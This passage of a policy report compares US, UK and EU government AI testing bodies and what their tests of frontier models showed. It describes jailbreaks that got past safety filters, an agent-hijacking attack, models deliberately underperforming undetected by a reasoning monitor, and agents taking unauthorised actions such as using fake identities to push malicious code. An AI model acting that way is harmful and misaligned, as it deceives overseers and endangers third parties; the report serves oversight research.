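The Commerce Department removed its announcement of the May agreements from its website the same month. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the link first returned an error message and then led to CAISI's general page, and that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The programme probably continued, since two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as before.

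### The three testers compared

UK AISI has much more money. It puts its funding at £66 million a year (roughly $90 million) and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In its annual report, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, has over 100 technical staff and has access agreements with the major developers. In October, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury announced this as a lump sum, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure.

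Sources differ on the size of the funding gap between Britain and the United States. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's money. The difference comes from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which raised CAISI's resources to about $15 million a year. That period ended on September 30, 2026, and the $10 million figure is the more recent one.

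The European Commission founded the AI Office in January 2024, according to the OECD. The office's total of 140 staff overstates its testing capacity, because it also promotes AI research and adoption. Over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to a Commission reply quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission was replying to a member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the news about Mythos, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027. A panel of 60 outside scientists also advises them.

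Pay is harder to compare. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found the office advertising jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed. It also reports that UK AISI can pay more than normal civil service rates. The ordinary US federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, with special arrangements for senior scientists. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more.

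| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's, according to Transformer | Over 100 technical staff in 2026; about 250 people in all in August 2025, according to Transformer | Over 140, of whom 71 work on safety and compliance |
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, plus the new £120 million | €46.5 million, a 2025 figure in Transformer that may not be annual |
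| Who can work there | Former developers' staff have led its teams | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles | EU citizens only |
| Security partners | National Security Agency and national laboratories, through TRAINS | National Cyber Security Centre | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements; no statute sets out its role | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
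| Answers to | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House | DSIT, with a move to the Cabinet Office under way | European Commission |

Only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. It can demand information and access to a model, and companies that refuse face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

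None of the three is independent in the way a central bank or a court is. UK AISI works close to the prime minister. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister directly. But closeness to political leaders isn't enough to ruin a testing body. UK AISI has continued to publish results that developers might dislike, which CAISI hasn't been free to do.

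Testers also depend on AI developers for experienced staff. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Leung also came from OpenAI, and her colleague Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind. A public body that refused to hire from developers would have few experienced candidates, though it may be wise to keep recent hires from working on their former employers' models. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic will also give up to £200 million in model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury. The laboratory is separate from UK AISI, but the credits give the government a financial tie to two companies whose models it tests.

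### What adequate testing would cost

The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from the Institute for Progress, which costed the tasks that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave to CAISI. It estimated that a "limited" centre would need $26 million a year to run basic tests on new American and foreign models, with little capacity to work with industry and foreign governments. An "equipped" centre that could do all the tasks would need $84 million.

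The larger figure includes $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and monitor the field. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing the findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing expertise into government. These add up to $52 million. The other $32 million covers management and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

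The calculation is based mainly on staff numbers. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone, or about $350,000 per person with NIST's other running costs included. It adds 10% for overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and 8% for computing. On these assumptions, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people and leave less than $6 million for computing. The think tank acknowledges that the salary assumption is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The computing figure looks more doubtful. UK AISI's experiments found that some dangerous abilities appear only in very long runs, so a centre that tests every important model at several computing budgets may need to spend much more, unless developers let it use their models free of charge.

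The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo, proposed an enlarged centre that would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the extra cost comes from security. Some tests require the tester to hold a copy of the model's weights, which a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The memo therefore calls for a computing facility that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by a hostile state. It adds that neither existing data centres nor AI companies meet this standard, so the government would have to pay for research as well as construction.

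The computers would be a small part of such a facility. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on a cluster of 16,000 chips, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 when the memo appeared, so 512 chips would be about 3% of Meta's cluster and 0.25% of Colossus. A tester needs far fewer chips than a developer because running a model takes much less computing than training one.

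Whether a government needs this facility depends on what it wants to check. If testers can reach the model on the developer's servers with the right tools, as Charnock and colleagues propose, the government avoids most of the set-up cost but has to trust those servers. Probably no government would accept that for tests that use nuclear weapon designs, so the secure facility is easiest to justify for a narrow set of classified tests.

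Both organisations want CAISI to grow, and neither estimate is an official budget. However, their estimates of running costs are reasonably close, and UK AISI's £66 million falls in the same range. The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That figure is less useful, because the difficulty of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the government testing it.

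The funding proposed in Washington is closer to the limited version. The president's budget request for 2027, which officials prepared before the release of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, included $27 million for CAISI. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million because a procedural rule stopped its supporters from proposing more. A discussion draft of a much broader bill would authorise $100 million, but Transformer judged in July that it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

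### Is money the main constraint?

CAISI is short of money and staff. At $350,000 per person, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. Its staff also have to assess Chinese models, help write standards and represent the United States abroad, so they don't spend all their time on American developers' thresholds.

Money explains less of CAISI's trouble than the budget comparison suggests. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, while UK AISI had tested more than 30 models with several times the funds. The counts aren't equivalent because CAISI's includes tests after release and may include several tests of one model. The British tests may also go deeper. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, a related model, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. This is consistent with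 a small budget limiting how thoroughly a team can test more than how many models it can test.

The departures of Burns and Fall and the block on CAISI publishing were political decisions, which a bigger budget wouldn't have prevented. CAISI exists at the administration's discretion. Congress could make it harder to sideline by writing its role into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would do. Transformer suggests that this stability might also attract staff, and the change would cost almost nothing.

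The case for legal authority is also strong, but the Mythos affair complicates it. The US government had the power to restrict Anthropic's models, and the Commerce Department did so through export controls.

Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities, and that his office appears to have tested the model days before it went offline. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but the evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome. Senior White House and Treasury figures fought over the decision instead. CAISI had no rule that required anyone to act on its findings, or at least respond to them.

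UK AISI shows how much a tester can do without legal powers if it has money, skilled staff and steady political support. Its access depends on developers' consent, however, and its political support may be less steady than it was. The Institute for Government warned that breaking up DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, would cause uncertainty and loss of focus. UK AISI has also changed leaders. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were signing as directors in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

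Hiring has been the main constraint on the AI Office in Brussels. It had the strongest legal mandate of the three but had open posts it couldn't fill. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. Transformer blamed low pay, months of procedure, the citizenship rule and pressure to balance nationalities. A larger budget would help only if the Commission also loosened its pay scales and recruitment rules. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. They would have about 110 with the posts planned for 2027. At least two of the office's staff left in 2025 for UK AISI, which has no regulatory powers.

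## What have government tests shown about developers' own risk ratings?

The most detailed results that government testers published in 2026 concern hacking. Testers can build a computer network and see whether a model can break into it, but they can't stage an epidemic to test a model. Where the results bear on a developer's own rating of a model, they support that rating. They are much weaker evidence on whether any developer has rated a model's risk too low, which is the mistake a government most needs to catch.

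### Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model much better at hacking than earlier ones. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test of that ability. The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

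Such exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. UK AISI therefore also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress at that limit. It failed on Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so this failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

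The Last Ones was an easy target by design, with no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. UK AISI could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test partly answered one of the five questions a government has to answer about a threshold, the one about a model's full ability. It did not show whether Anthropic's safeguards worked or how the company used the model internally.

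Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested a month later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are a small sample, and if the two versions were equally able, their nine total successes would still split 6 to 3 or more in the newer version's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress.

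### Was the leap real?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the fullest outside review of the evidence. It separates two abilities that an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means working out how to use the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't.

Epoch AI found a real jump in exploitation ability. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to several early comparisons that used an older internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while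 Anthropic's partners had a much stronger version.

UK AISI's simulated networks were among the tests that most raised Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index, so Epoch AI's finding doesn't independently confirm UK AISI's. Many other scores in the index came from the developers' own reports, so it isn't fully independent of them either.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. The increase may reflect a much better model or more searching, since Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in free use, and a bigger search will find more flaws with any competent model. The maintainers of curl, which had already been heavily audited and scanned with other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Mozilla,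 by contrast, compared the model to elite human researchers. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

A government tester could settle much of this by running an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget. The result would matter for thresholds because a definition like OpenAI's requires a model to find flaws as well as exploit them, and exploitation scores alone can't show that it does both.

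### How far does the Astra test support OpenAI's "Critical" rating?

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its top cybersecurity rating, Critical, on 1 September 2026. Most of the evidence it published that day concerned one of the two routes to that rating, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many real systems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known flaws in browser software. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by human specialists, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system.

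Three months later, a government test provided evidence on the other route, a new kind of attack on hardened targets. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, this one contained no weak route planted by the testers. The models received only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

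| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen a model do on its earlier networks. Some news coverage compared the five months it took to build Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run of just over five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, and does not show how long human attackers would need.

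UK AISI listed many limits to its test. Safeguards were off, and although automatic protection software was running, no security team was watching for intruders. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the testers had switched off some standard Windows protections that didn't work properly in the simulation. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models still had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker with a foothold. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside.

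UK AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating, specifically on carrying out a new attack from a general goal. The results strongly support two parts of that definition, that the models worked without human help and that they found attack routes nobody had planted. They are weaker evidence that the target was hardened, because OpenAI never defined "hardened" and UK AISI tested one network with some of its defences missing. The test provides no evidence on the other way to reach a Critical rating, which concerns flaws in many real systems. The main public evidence on that still comes from OpenAI.

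Irregular, a private security company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. It saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, however. This is a reason for caution about the Critical rating but doesn't refute it, since Irregular's "fully hardened" may be a higher bar than OpenAI's "hardened". The rating depends heavily on a word that each tester can interpret differently. Astra succeeded in every one of Irregular's simulated network attacks but in only 52% of its tasks on evading detection, barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. An attentive security team, which Zero Energy lacked, might therefore have stopped some of the attacks that worked there.

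The test was run with the safeguards off, so it doesn't show whether the public version is safe. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to trick its models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy runs can't be used to check the 91.5% figure.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure deserves more attention than it got because this was one of the few public government tests of a model that a developer had placed below a threshold. OpenAI had rated Sol High but not Critical. The result fits that rating but doesn't prove it was right, since UK AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

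Building tests that are hard enough is becoming a problem. UK AISI expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new trend. Once the best models solve a network every time, testers can't use it to rank them or measure how far they are above a threshold.

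### Testing models without the developer's help

A government doesn't need a developer's consent to test a model whose weights are public. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

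Testers who have the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and repeat an attack as often as their computing resources allow. They also know they are testing the same model the public can download. But the test comes after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a less clear-cut example. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its own deadline for releasing the weights. The two institutes did not say whether Moonshot had agreed to the tests, and they ran only a selection of them because of how the company hosted the model. Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reports, so any government can now repeat the tests without asking the company.

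Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and the average number of steps is a better guide to its ability. Still, that one success showed that a model with public weights could take over a small, weakly defended network.

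In the hacking tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. They described all these results as preliminary, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark.

### Safeguard tests that led to changes

Government testers have had their clearest effect on safeguards. In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of the filters that Anthropic used to block dangerous requests, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found weaknesses before and after release, including one that allowed a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the protections for many kinds of harmful request, in this case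 by hiding the requests from the filters. Patching only that method would have left similar ones working, so Anthropic restructured its defences.

The testers had far more access than usual. Anthropic gave them versions of its models with no protection, some protection and full protection, along with documents on how the filters worked. They could also see the score a filter gave each request.

OpenAI had a similar arrangement with UK AISI for its safeguards against biological misuse, beginning in May 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings and more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI fixed problems, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again. UK AISI was still finding universal attacks by the end, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who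 tried.

CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. Its team then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

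Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. The accounts are still good evidence that government testers can find weaknesses developers miss, because neither company gains by inventing flaws in its own product.

### Biology and loss of control

ChatGPT Agent was also the first product OpenAI rated High for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). UK AISI tested whether the product's safeguards held but did not check whether High was the right rating. OpenAI says CAISI had been evaluating its models' chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, but its account includes no scores from that work.

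GPT-6 Astra has the same biological rating. OpenAI describes it as a precaution, since the model passed the cut-off in three of four tests and two of those may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI also ran four tests of design skills that matter for the Critical level, and Astra stayed below the cut-off in all of them. An outside check would be most valuable for the Critical level, because wrongly ruling it out would leave a more dangerous model with weaker safeguards. This is difficult because scores on written questions can't show whether someone could do the laboratory work. Studies with people in a real laboratory would be better evidence, and OpenAI acknowledges that further studies of this kind could change its conclusion.

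UK AISI's work on whether people can monitor Astra is the closest thing to a public government test of loss of control. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their written reasoning, which works less well if a model can do more without writing its reasoning down or can control what it writes. UK AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra followed instructions about how its reasoning should look, such as avoiding certain words, 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol.

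UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model does so. It ran out of time for tests in which the model acts over many steps. It also warned that the mathematics result might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

In its own tests, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra secretly underperforming, although it had no evidence that the model does this unprompted. This weakens every rating that rests on a low score, including OpenAI's judgement that Astra is below the High level for AI self-improvement, its category for models that speed up AI research. UK AISI's monitoring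 tests did not address that judgement.

### Why no test found a rating too low

None of these government tests showed that a developer's capability rating was too high or too low. The table shows how each test can help check a threshold.

| Models tested | What government testers did | Question the test addressed | How the result compares with the developer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Set it to attack two simulated networks | Full ability | Supports Anthropic's description of a leap |
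| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Set them to attack a hardened network | Full ability | Supports Critical |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Set it to attack the same network | Full ability | Consistent with High, but only as a failed attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Measured its control over its written reasoning | Full ability, and indirectly whether monitoring works | Agrees with OpenAI that monitoring has become harder |
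| GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | Tested hacking ability and safeguards | Full ability and safeguards | Involved no developer's rating |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 | Attacked the protections | Safeguards | Found weaknesses that the developers had missed |

The ratings may be right, since OpenAI is cautious when its tests are inconclusive. But the published results would look much the same if some ratings were wrong.

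One reason is that governments don't publish everything they find. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, despite the administration's block on publishing, but both models are Chinese, so the reports didn't check an American company's rating.

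A disagreement may also be resolved before the public can see it. If a government tester shows a company that an unreleased model is over a threshold, the company can raise its rating, and the published documents will then show no disagreement. Similarly, in 2025 testers privately reported weaknesses in safeguards, and the companies described these weaknesses after fixing many of them. The public would see a contradiction only if a company rejected the tester's finding and the tester was free to publish it.

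Accidents can supply evidence that planned tests don't. In 2026, AI agents running a hacking benchmark for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, its highest risk level, was not involved, so a model below that level caused a serious incident. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had rated the model too low, because the Critical definition requires more than one successful break-in.

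A government looking for ratings that are too low would have to concentrate on models that developers have placed just under a threshold, and give them the largest testing budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol was such a model, but UK AISI tested it alongside two stronger ones and did not establish whether a longer attempt would have succeeded.

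## Who decides who may use and test security-focused models?

UK AISI could test the Astra models at full strength only because OpenAI supplied versions without cyber safeguards. Companies kept several of the strongest hacking models of 2026 off general sale, so governments had to ask the developers for access, whether to test the models or to protect their own networks. From June, US allies also needed the US government's agreement.

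Governments want these models for defence because people have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. In April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that serious attacks were ceasing to depend on a few highly skilled criminals. A government without such a model can still install the patches that others produce. But it can't search its own tax or defence software for the flaws an attacker's model would find, and outsiders can't easily do this for it.

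### Anthropic picks the first defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven partners that would get its model Mythos Preview, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic chose the partners, though it had discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials.

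Britain got early access through UK AISI. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute had run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier models. EU bodies had to negotiate, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates Anthropic's offer to the EU to early June, after weeks of talks.

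The White House seems to have wanted wider access to Anthropic's Mythos model for itself while limiting access for others. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported on 17 April that the administration was seeking wider access. Within about two weeks, it objected to Anthropic's plan to give some 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that an official cited security and a shortage of computing power. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quoted Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

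On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. The White House had opposed an expansion half that size. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand, so officials may have influenced the list. At this stage they could delay or persuade the company, but Anthropic still made the decision.

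### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern.

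US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in real time, and it suspended both versions for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

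The government acted on findings from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards with a prompt that led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor bypass, because every other model the company tried could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have judged the weakness correctly and still been slow to deal with it.

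Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The company also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could no longer publish its own assessments, so the public knows the government's finding only through the company being tested.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both versions, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained available only to the approved American organisations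 while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government.

The US government gained most from this. For two weeks nobody could use Mythos 5 without its permission, and for the next four days it chose the customers. The broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the controls if the company failed to do so. Anthropic separately committed to giving government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, with staff and computing power to help them. Some of this continued work begun nearly two years earlier.

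Allied governments lost the most when a dispute between two American companies and the US government ended their access to the model, though they had no part in it. Chatham House notes that the directive cancelled the EU's access only days after it was offered, and European officials complained to Semafor that they now depended on decisions made in Washington.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners. Bloomberg counted 20 of them, according to The Stack, a technology news site. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the release at the government's request and told officials who was taking part. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. The government had not ordered the company to limit the release, but refusing would have been a considerable risk, because the newest models of OpenAI's main rival were offline at the time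 by order of the same government.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving UK AISI access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' finding that this was the first major model a company had withheld from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Fable 5.1, a version of the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. British testers could attack those safeguards as customers, but they couldn't measure what the model does without them.

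Anthropic gave no reason for withholding its latest model from UK pre-release testing. It may have been under pressure from the US government, since the launch announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and mentioned coordinating with the government on expanding access. It may also have been responding to incidents in UK AISI's own tests that summer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one, the agent created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anthropic accepted that its model had behaved badly and paused some external hacking tests.

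Neither explanation fits perfectly. If the pause was the reason, it's odd that American testers got the model, unless Anthropic trusted their security more. If Washington was the reason, it's odd that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 when only American organisations could use it.

Evidence of pressure from Washington grew stronger on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

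Yet a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only about three weeks earlier (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). This fits the policy if American agencies had finished testing Astra first, because the request concerned the order of testing and did not rule out British tests.

The official's reasoning is more convincing about who may use these models than about who may test them. A foreign company with an unrestricted model could find flaws in software that American agencies also run before those agencies fix them. UK AISI mostly has models attack practice systems, so giving it a model exposes American software mainly if the model escapes or leaks. The summer's incidents showed that this risk is real, but American testers have to manage it too.

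*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the models affected by the delay. All three had launched on 22 September. A tester who gets a model after its launch can still find weaknesses, but the company can no longer fix them before customers and attackers have the model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that early access would continue. The Telegraph credited his lobbying. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic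 models before release*, 2026).

### What access Britain and the EU have now

OpenAI continued to cooperate with Britain despite the dispute, and UK AISI published its December results on the Astra models seven weeks after the reversal. Britain's position with Anthropic is less clear. When the dispute became public in September, neither side would say whether the institute would receive Mythos 5.1 later, and Narayan's assurance in October did not name specific models.

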